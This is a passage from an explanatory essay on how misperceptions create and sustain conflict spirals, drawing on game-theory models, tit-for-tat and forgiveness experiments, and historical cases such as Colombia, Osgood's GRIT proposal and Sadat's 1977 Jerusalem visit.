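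Acemoglu and Wolitzky excluded such experiments to keep the model simple. Real parties think ahead, so some could escape a trap that holds the model's players, perhaps by forgiving an occasional defection. But some hostile parties would also think ahead and cooperate in order to deceive, so a friendly move would no longer prove that the sender was benign.

Parties to a real conflict may also learn more about each other than Ann and Ben can. *New Perspectives on Trust in International Conflicts* (2026) argues that conflict helps parties learn about each other's interests and identities, and that dealing with it successfully can create bonds between them. Ann and Ben have only two moves, and in the trap both types choose the same one, so neither can learn about the other this way. Rivals who also exchange prisoners or keep a local truce have more evidence about each other.

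### When each generation remembers only the last act

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models players who don't know how their quarrel began. Suppose Ben's and Ann's houses pass down through their families, and all members of a family are of the same type. Each generation knows how many rounds the families have played but sees only the neighbours' latest opening move. It responds to that move and then opens the next round.

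Suppose both families are benign, and Ann misreads Ben's first move:

- **Ann** sees a defection when there has been only one chance of a misreading. Her mistrust is 0.81, so she opens the second round by defecting.
- **Ben's daughter** sees Ann defect but knows nothing about the hedge. There have now been two chances for a misreading to start a quarrel, so her mistrust is 0.69, and she opens the third round by defecting.
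- **Ann's son** sees that defection after three chances of a misreading. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and his mistrust is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.271) = 0.61. This is just below 0.63, so he opens the fourth round with cooperation.

Ann's son cooperates even though he has no new evidence that Ben's family is friendly. A single misreading at any time since the first round would have produced the same quarrel, so the quarrel is now weaker evidence that Ben's family is hostile than it was earlier. If Ben's daughter, or whoever has replaced her, reads his gesture correctly, Ben's family knows that Ann's is friendly, and the peace holds until the next misreading.

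Forgetting prolongs the conflict, because Ben's daughter would not hold Ann's defection against her if she knew that Ann had misread her father. But forgetting also ends it. If Ann's son remembered exactly what his mother thought she saw in the first round, his mistrust would be 0.81, the same as hers, and he would not try peace either.

A family that sees a defection after t chances for a misreading will try peace again once

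μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)) < 1 − l / ((1 + l)(1 − π)),

where μ is the initial mistrust. The smallest such t is the length of the cycle. With μ at 0.3 and π at 0.1, this means that 0.9ᵗ has to be below 0.748. Two rounds give 0.81 and three give 0.729, so a benign family tries peace every three rounds. At π = 0.01, 0.99ᵗ has to be below 0.782, which takes 25 rounds.

In the table below, a round counts as conflict if at least one player defects, and both families are benign.

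| Chance of a misreading (π) | Mistrust after a misreading in the first round | Rounds between attempts at peace | Average rounds of conflict after a misreading, before the next attempt | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 3 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 25 | 13.5 | 12% |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 242 | 126 | 11% |

Cutting the probability of a misreading, π, from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the time in conflict by only about a third. A player who expects few mistakes treats an apparent defection as strong evidence of hostility, so the families need many more rounds before they can believe that a mistake started their quarrel. As π approaches zero, the share of time in conflict falls only to about 11%.

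Lower initial mistrust helps more. With π at 0.01, reducing mistrust from 0.3 to 0.1 would shorten the cycle from 25 rounds to 6 and cut the share of time spent in conflict from 12% to about 3%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky proved that conflict disappears as both mistrust and the chance of a misreading approach zero.

The same mathematics applies to a benign group that includes some extremists. If a tenth of its members act aggressively whatever its leaders want, the other side sees the same mixture of signals as it would if π were 0.1. A group with very few extremists may therefore suffer badly when one of them acts, because its rival has little reason to think the attacker was unrepresentative.

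Real families would not retry peace on a fixed schedule. In another version of the model, players do not know how many rounds have passed. A benign player who sees a defection tries peace at random, about a third of the time when π is 0.1 and 4% of the time when it is 0.01. Under Acemoglu and Wolitzky's equations, players see defections in 25% and 22% of rounds respectively, so conflict is more common than when players know the round. If players remember several past acts instead of one, benign players still keep returning to cooperation, but at irregular intervals.

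Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main historical example is Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought civil wars in 1851, 1854, 1859–63, 1876, 1884–85, 1895 and 1899–1902. After about four decades of more peaceful relations, conflict resumed in the 1940s, and the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off the period known as La Violencia. Mobs rioted in Bogotá, and the Conservatives saw the riots as a Liberal move against them. In 1957, hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the parties to an agreement to share power, which suggests that the peace did not depend on more moderate leaders taking over.

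The pattern resembles a cycle, but misreading is only one possible cause of it. In the 1940s, Conservatives also feared that the Liberals' growing popularity would shut them out of power permanently. That was a real conflict of interest, even if they exaggerated the danger. The political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn argues that the parties made peace because they had learned the value of compromise and were horrified by the violence. In the model, by contrast, a family tries peace because it decides the quarrel is poor evidence of the other side's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that establishing whether this happens in real conflicts would take serious empirical work.

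Disagreement about how a conflict began is easier to document. Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, observes that one side starts the story with a bomb and the other with the invasion that led to it. In his words, "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence". Such disputes fit the model, but they can also arise because each side chooses the version that excuses its own actions.

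### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

These spirals can happen only if people become more hostile when they see signs of hostility in another group. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) examined this reaction in a part of Croatia near the Serbian border, where Serbs and Croats had fought in the 1990s. Serbian public radio broadcast nationalist material for listeners in Serbia, but its signal also reached some Croatian villages and not others, so the researchers could compare villages with and without it.

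*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna et al., 2014) reports that many Croats listened to Serbian radio when they could, mostly for the nonpolitical programmes. In villages with reception, extreme nationalist parties won more votes and ethnically offensive graffiti was more common. It also reports that some voters had switched to these parties from a more moderate nationalist one. Villages with reception might have differed in other ways, but a laboratory experiment supported the result. Croatian students who heard the same stations became more hostile to Serbs.

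Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the study as evidence suggesting that distrust is a key driver of conflict spirals. The study is good evidence that signs of hostility from one group can make another more hostile, even after a decade of peace. Its evidence for distrust is less direct, because votes and graffiti do not show what people thought Serbs intended to do. Listeners may have become angry at being insulted without becoming more afraid of an attack.

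It is also unclear whether anyone misread anything. The programmes were nationalist, so Croats may have understood them correctly. The study covers only how Croats reacted, whereas a spiral would require Serbs to notice the votes or graffiti and become more hostile in turn. The broadcasts do resemble a misunderstanding in one way, because people making programmes for Serbia might have had little idea of how they sounded across the border.

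### How much conflict is tragic

Scholars call a conflict tragic if both parties would have preferred peace. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd predicted that tragic spirals would be "a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this prediction holds when the parties meet only once. It fails, they argue, when the parties meet repeatedly and have short memories, because rarer misreadings then cause longer conflicts. They consider their result closer to the views of the realists Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, who thought tragic conflict was common.

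Using the numbers above, suppose that 30% of parties really are hostile, so initial mistrust is accurate. Then both parties are benign in 49% of pairs. The other 51% include at least one hostile party and are always in conflict.

If each pair plays one round with π at 0.1, a tenth of the benign pairs fight, which is 4.9% of all pairs and about 9% of those in conflict. At π = 0.01, the tragic share of conflict falls to about 1%, as Kydd predicted. The conflict trap gives the same figures in the long run, because only a misreading in the first round causes it. With short memories, tragic conflict makes up about 15% of rounds in conflict at π = 0.1 and still 10% at π = 0.01.

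Acemoglu and Wolitzky are therefore right that better information need not eliminate tragic conflict. But with these numbers, most conflict still involves a hostile party, as Kydd argues, even in the model they use against him. That changes if people greatly overestimate how common hostility is. If only 5% of parties were hostile but everyone still started with mistrust of 0.3, just over half of all conflict would be tragic in the short-memory version at π = 0.01.

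So the answer depends on how many parties really are hostile, and historians disagree about that even in the most closely studied cases. Kydd concluded that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. This contradicts the common view that both sides were willing to compromise but mistrust prevented it.

Many scholars have described the First World War as one that no European leader wanted. Edward Grey, British foreign secretary when it began, blamed an arms race in which each side took the other's purchases as hostile. But Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, notes that many historians have found aggressive motives among the continental powers before 1914, citing Fritz Fischer's work on Germany. He also shows that an arms build-up can rationally increase a rival's fear even if nobody is biased. Rising suspicion before a war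 therefore does not prove that either side made a mistake.

Rosato claims in the Spring 2026 issue of *International Security* that great powers are always in a security dilemma. Offence-defence theory, which grew largely out of Jervis's work, holds instead that states can sometimes escape the dilemma or cooperate in spite of it, for instance when defence is easier than attack. Rosato argues that his own structural realist theory, which explains states' behaviour by the lack of any authority above them, better fits the logic of the problem and the history of the great powers from 1871 to 1990.

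Rosato's claim is about competition for the means to security, which is much more common than war, so it doesn't contradict Kydd's estimate of how many conflicts are tragic. If he is right, a great power that arms itself reveals little about its motives, because a benign one would do much the same. Rivals would then be like Ann and Ben in the trap, where they no longer learn anything from each other's defection. But a condition that always applies cannot by itself explain why some pairs of great powers went to war and others did not.

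How a state should act depends on the kind of rival it faces. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages and communicating resolve. An insecure state is harder to deal with, because the same measures can frighten it. If Ann and Ben are both benign and caught in a conflict trap, each will see the other's attempts to deter as more of the behaviour that made deterrence seem necessary.

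## Preventing and repairing a misreading

Ben could probably have avoided the quarrel over the hedge by speaking to Ann before he trimmed it. Once she had mistaken the trimming for a land grab, he needed to learn what she thought she had seen before reacting to her anger.

### Before the gesture

Ben should start by asking somebody from Ann's village whether well-meaning or ill-meaning neighbours there would be more likely to bring a gift after a quarrel. Asking only whether people like gifts wouldn't tell him this. If ill-meaning neighbours would be more likely to bring one, he should keep the gift at home. Trying to imagine Ann's view is a poor substitute for asking, because people are bad at guessing fears they do not share.

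The evidence for asking an adviser is indirect. In Weber and Camerer's experiment with merged firms, participants expected the merger to go better than it did, which suggests that people do not easily notice when they need help interpreting others. The adviser may also be unlike Ann, have an interest in the quarrel, or spoil the plan by how they describe it to her.

Ben should then tell Ann what he is going to do and what he means by it. If he says on Monday that he will trim the hedge on Saturday, back to the old wire and no further, she can compare the cut with what he said. The same explanation given on Sunday, after the cut, would be much weaker evidence, because a neighbour caught moving the boundary would offer it too. A brief statement about norms changed how people responded to angry negotiators, but it came from the researchers, who had nothing to gain by misleading the participants.

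An announcement mainly helps Ann see the act correctly. It is still weak evidence of Ben's motives, because he could say the same thing whatever they were. And if he then didn't trim the hedge on Saturday, he would seem to have broken a promise. Misreadings also do more harm when they are rarer.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, studied three cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union limited its own weapons without first securing a treaty. They advise governments that want to rebuild trust to discuss such a step privately with the other side before announcing it, so that the other side is less likely to dismiss it as propaganda. Private notice may not be enough. Gorbachev proposed a halt to nuclear tests in a letter to Reagan on 10 June 1985, seven weeks before he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing unilaterally, but the United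 States did not join in.

Finally, Ben should choose an act that he and Ann value alike, so that she does not underestimate how much he is giving up. A payment into a solicitor's account is easier for both to value than moving a shed. Bidgood and Revill suggest, in a related point about weapons, that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their forces. A country that has just finished a round of tests gives up less by stopping than one that is about to begin. The drawback is that a hostile Ann would gain more from Ben's offer if it is something she values highly.

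### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood combined several of these measures in a plan for ending the arms race, which he set out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side begins alone, without waiting for an agreement:

1. It says publicly that it intends to reduce tension, and announces each step before taking it.
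2. It invites the other side to respond in kind but does not make the step conditional on a promise to do so.
3. It carries out the step on schedule, in a way the other side can check.
4. It continues for some time even if the other side doesn't respond.
5. It takes bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates, and keeps enough strength throughout to defend itself.

Osgood also wanted the steps to differ in kind. A troop cut, a cultural exchange and the release of a prisoner are unlikely to share one selfish explanation, so they avoid the problem Ann faced earlier, when a shortage of money could have explained everything Ben did.

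A deeply mistrustful receiver may need several gestures before she can cooperate, as Ann did when her trust in Ben was 0.05. If Ben gave up after one cold response, he would never gain her cooperation.

However, a patient hostile party could take the early, unanswered steps as easily as a benign party, because cooperating is a greater sacrifice for a hostile party than for a benign one only when the other side cooperates too. Ann will therefore learn most from what Ben does after she has begun to reciprocate.

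Scholars disagree about whether steps meant to signal cooperative intent should be easy to undo. Harvard's Belfer Center describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger the side taking them, but large and indisputable enough to show a real change. Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that are costly and hard to reverse. A reversible step protects the sender, but a hostile sender can take it back too. Osgood addressed this by starting with steps that the sender could survive if they failed, and raising the stakes later.

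Laboratory tests mostly supported Osgood. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a programmed partner. Announcing a cooperative intention and then acting on it increased cooperation. In a 1978 experiment by Lindskold and Collins, a partner that followed Osgood's rules drew more cooperation from both individuals and groups than one that copied the participant's last move. But the programmed partner always did what it announced and could safely absorb losses. The students were also playing for small stakes, so they had much less to fear than a government that might lose a war.

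The best-known real case is President Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and according to the Belfer Center, this led directly to that year's test ban treaty. A faster exchange began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced large changes to American nuclear forces and challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Gorbachev replied with his own on 5 October. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994.

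Osgood's method probably does not explain all of this. By September 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments had urgent reasons of their own to bring scattered nuclear weapons under control. Reciprocal steps may be easiest when the parties already want the same thing and lack only the time to negotiate.

### After the gesture

As soon as Ben has cut the hedge, he should show Ann the result and ask, "Where do you think I cut it?" This is a better question than "Are you pleased?", because she may be displeased for reasons unrelated to the hedge. They can then check her answer with a tape measure before arguing about motives. Bidgood and Revill similarly advise governments to show publicly that they have taken a step, whether or not the other side reciprocates or believes them.

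Ann should also tell Ben how his act looked to her, even if she is sure she saw it correctly. If she simply retaliates, he has to guess whether she is hostile or mistaken. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two benign parties recover from any misperception they both know about. She could say that from her kitchen window it looked as if he had cut half a metre into her side, which leaves more room for an error than "you stole my garden".

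The main risk is that either of them may lie. Ann could pretend to have seen an offence in order to get compensation, and a hostile Ben could claim that a real encroachment was an accident. A government may also be reluctant to explain what it saw, because doing so could reveal how it gathers intelligence.

### Why strict tit-for-tat fails when people make mistakes

Neighbours and rival states deal with each other repeatedly, so they also need a rule for responding to apparent defections. The best known is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs never made a move by mistake or misread each other's moves.

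Suppose Ann and Ben are both benign, move at the same time in each round, and use tit-for-tat. Ann misreads Ben's first move, and nobody makes another mistake:

| Round | Both are strict | Ben lets Ann's defection pass | Ann learns of her mistake and accepts the retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate, but Ann sees a defection | Same | Same |
| 2 | Ann defects, Ben cooperates | Same | Same |
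| 3 | Ann cooperates, Ben defects | Both cooperate | Ann cooperates, Ben defects |
| 4 | Ann defects, Ben cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 5 | Ann cooperates, Ben defects | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

If both are strict, they take turns punishing each other. Each gets 0.5 in one round and −0.5 in the next, which averages 0, the same as permanent mutual defection. A second misreading can lock them into defecting every round. If Ann misreads Ben's cooperation in round 4, both defect in round 5 and keep defecting, because neither will stop first.

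In 1985, Per Molander showed that if players can also mistake a defection for cooperation, two strict tit-for-tat players do no better in the long run than if each tossed a coin in every round, however rare the mistakes are. For benign players with the table's payoffs, the average payoff is then 0.25 instead of 1.

The middle column shows generosity, which means letting some apparent defections pass. A player who forgave on a fixed schedule would be easy to exploit, so generous players usually forgive at random. In the table below, Ann misreads 10% of cooperative moves as defections and always recognises a real defection. When Ben is benign, he follows the same rule and makes the same mistakes. The last two columns use the hostile payoffs.

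| Apparent defections forgiven | Rounds in which each benign player cooperates, in the long run | Hostile Ben's average payoff if he always defects | Hostile Ben's average payoff if he always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 33% | 83% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Forgiving a third of apparent defections restores most of the cooperation that strict players would lose, and still gives a hostile Ben who cares about later rounds a reason to cooperate. If Ann forgives more than 44%, he does better by always defecting. Molander looked for this limit, the most a player can forgive without rewarding defection. It is one half with the hostile payoffs and very rare mistakes. A hostile Ben who cares only about today will defect anyway, and Ann loses 0.5 each time she cooperates with him.

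The last column of the round-by-round table shows contrition, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts one round of punishment without hitting back. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to mistakes, but contrition restored cooperation even faster against players who had. Contrition also has the advantage of not excusing other players' deliberate defections.

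But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, where the player at fault can know about the error. Ann doesn't know she misread the hedge. She thinks Ben defected first, so she sees nothing to be contrite about until he finds out what she saw and corrects her. Generosity works even if nobody discovers the mistake, so it suits parties who cannot talk.

In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar tested the effect of slight generosity on cooperation. Participants decided how many coins to give a partner whose responses the researchers had programmed. Sometimes a player's partner received fewer coins than the player had meant to give. These accidents reduced cooperation when the programmed partner returned exactly what it had received, but returning one extra coin each time overcame this effect. The researchers warn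 that more generous strategies are easier to exploit, and that generosity may backfire if many people are exploitative or competitive.

### How much people forgive, and who takes advantage

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, choosing their own strategies. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. In the main versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's.

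A player who cooperated gave up some payoff, and the partner gained between 1.5 and 4 times that amount. Each player therefore had a reason to exploit the partner in any single round, and only the prospect of later rounds made cooperation worthwhile. When the ratio was 2, the payoffs were exactly four times those in the hostile column of the payoff table.

At ratios of 2 or more, players cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. They were often lenient and kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two thirds of the time, but only 42% of the time when the ratio was 4 and the computer reversed no choices. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Once cooperation had broken down, they were slower to forgive, resuming it in 18% to 33% of the rounds in which they could have.

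Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated how much each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people had used. At a ratio of 4, a player who waited for two defections in a row before retaliating would earn 29.7 points per game. Strict tit-for-tat would earn 29.0, a player who never forgave would earn 24.0, and one who always defected would earn 21.0. Leniency probably gained so little over tit-for-tat because so many partners were lenient themselves. At a ratio of 1.5, where cooperation could not be sustained, constant defection earned the most.

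Lenient players could also be exploited. Suppose Ann ignores single defections and retaliates only after two in a row. A hostile Ben can defect every other round without provoking her. He averages 0.75 instead of the 0.5 he would get from steady cooperation, while she averages 0.25 instead of 1. In the experiment, players could have earned more by defecting first and then playing a lenient strategy, but hardly anyone tried it. The gain over the best cooperative strategy was about 5% at a ratio of 2 and almost nothing at 4. Rivals with years to study each other might be quicker to find ways to exploit leniency.

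The experiment also left out the hardest part of Ann and Ben's problem, which was that Ben did not know how his trimming had looked. In the experiment, a player whose cooperative choice had turned into a defection always knew it, and could understand why the partner retaliated.

### Claims that it was an accident

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, added messages to a very similar game, which 312 people played in Nottingham. In half the sessions, players had to tell their partner in each round which move they had chosen. The computer again reversed one choice in eight, but it never changed the messages. A player could therefore tell a partner that a defection was an accident, whether or not that was true.

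| Return on cooperation | Cooperation in the first round, without and with messages | Cooperation overall, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost | 47%, 60% | 33%, 44% |
| 1.5 times the cost | 39%, 28% | 25%, 21% |

Messages helped when players already had a good reason to cooperate. When the return on cooperation was lower, they seem to have done some harm at the start, although that result is less certain and the overall difference could easily be due to chance. Arechar and colleagues suggest that when cooperation does not pay, a claim to have meant well isn't credible and may make partners more suspicious.

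Most messages were honest (78% at the higher return and 68% at the lower), but most excuses were false. When a partner saw a defection with the message "I chose to cooperate", the defection was an accident only 24% of the time at the higher return and 8% at the lower. Nearly everyone lied at least once, though most people lied in fewer than a third of their messages.

Players were more forgiving of a single excuse after a good round than of repeated excuses. At the higher return, they cooperated 52% of the time after an excuse if the partner had cooperated and said so in the round before, but only 16% of the time after two excuses in a row. When a partner admitted defecting after a good round, they cooperated 29% of the time, so the excuse itself made a difference. Ann might likewise accept Ben's first claim of an accident if his record is good, and ask for proof the next time. However, these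 figures do not show that this approach earned players the most.

A single conversation at the start is unlikely to be enough. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that talking before play produced very high cooperation at first. This initial talk was enough to keep cooperation high only when players could see each other's moves clearly; otherwise, they needed to keep talking.

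### Reassuring in private or in public

Ben must also decide whether to tell the rest of the street. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, studied this choice by extending Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of families with short memories to include a message that lowers the sender's payoff. In their version, people can also mistake defection for cooperation, and a benign family member who remembers a defection may send the message to reassure the next opponent. Hostile members sometimes send it too, so with the table's payoffs it raises the receiver's trust only to even odds.

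A private message makes conflict start less often, because it calms some encounters that would otherwise have gone wrong. But once a conflict has begun, it lasts just as long as it would without messages, because the next generation has no record of the message and relies on what it thinks it saw. The conflict ends only when somebody mistakes a defection for cooperation. If that happens 10% of the time, conflicts last ten rounds on average.

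Now suppose there is a small chance that the message and its outcome leak to everyone in later generations. A leaked success can lock in peace, because each side expects the other to cooperate from then on. After a leaked failure, receivers may stop believing reassurances, which prolongs the conflict and can make it permanent. Both outcomes are possible with the same payoffs and chance of a leak, so the result depends on what the public comes to expect. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless institutions or audiences are likely to treat one success as the start of a lasting peace.

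The argument's formula for when a benign sender will give something up to reassure the receiver is doubtful, because it omits the sender's loss from then cooperating with a hostile receiver, which is 0.5 in the payoff table. With that loss included, a sender whose mistrust is above 0.5 would rather defect even after sending the message. The results are therefore more plausible for mildly alarmed parties than for bitter enemies. The general point about leaks depends less on this formula, since a public record can change what later parties expect however much the sender gave up to send the message.

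Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite a study of Berlin Crisis documents by Katagiri and Min (2019), which found that officials often treated private statements as more credible than public ones. Parties can also use both channels, preparing a step in private and announcing it when it is likely to succeed.

### Sadat in 1972 and 1977

In July 1972, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt ordered about 15,000 Soviet military advisers out of the country, a move often described as a signal of peaceful intent. American officials had long wanted the Soviet forces gone, but Sadat neither warned them nor asked for anything in return. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the news surprised Washington, and he reportedly wondered why Sadat had not demanded concessions first. The United States opened a secret channel to Cairo, and Kissinger met Sadat's national security adviser in February 1973, but American policy hardly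 changed. That October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

Sadat complained in his autobiography, *In Search of Identity* (1978), that the Soviet government had delayed promised weapons. He was also angry that its summit with Nixon in May had called for military relaxation in the Middle East, and he wrote that he could not fight a war while Soviet experts were in Egypt. This account makes it hard to see their expulsion as a friendly gesture that the Americans missed. Sadat wrote that foreign governments wrongly concluded from the expulsion that he had decided not to fight, and that this mistake suited him.

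Sadat wrote after the war had raised his standing, so he had reason to make the expulsion look like part of a plan. Even so, a leader preparing for war and a leader turning towards Washington could both have sent the advisers home. The expulsion had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that Sadat wanted peace with Israel. The Americans may have missed an opening for better relations with Egypt, but they had little reason to infer that he was giving up the option of war.

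His second move was much easier to interpret. In September 1977, his envoy Hassan Tuhami secretly met the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, in Morocco. On 9 November, Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he was willing to go to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and Israel invited him. He arrived on 19 November and addressed the Knesset the next day in a speech televised around the world. He said that a psychological barrier of suspicion made up 70% of the problem. He also stated his terms, including Israeli withdrawal from the land it occupied in 1967, and said he had not come to make a separate peace.

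The visit had many of the features this section has recommended. Sadat prepared it privately, announced it, explained it and set out its limits. Both sides understood the value of an Arab president speaking in Jerusalem, because Israel had sought recognition for decades and Arab governments had refused it. He could not undo the visit, and it hurt him politically at once. His foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, resigned, and several Arab governments denounced him.

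Some Israelis still feared a trick. Days before Sadat arrived, the army's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned in a newspaper interview that the visit might be cover for another attack. Egypt had attacked by surprise in 1973, so the worry was reasonable. The visit also left the terms of peace unsettled. Talks stalled within weeks, and Egypt and Israel signed a treaty only in March 1979, after President Jimmy Carter had mediated for 13 days at Camp David.

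Sadat had motives besides reassurance in 1977 as well. He wanted the Sinai back, Egypt's economy was in trouble, and he had little faith in the planned international conference at Geneva. Fahmy later argued that Sadat had given away Egypt's strongest bargaining card for nothing by going to Jerusalem. The two episodes also had different receivers and a war between them, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference came from preparing and explaining the second move.
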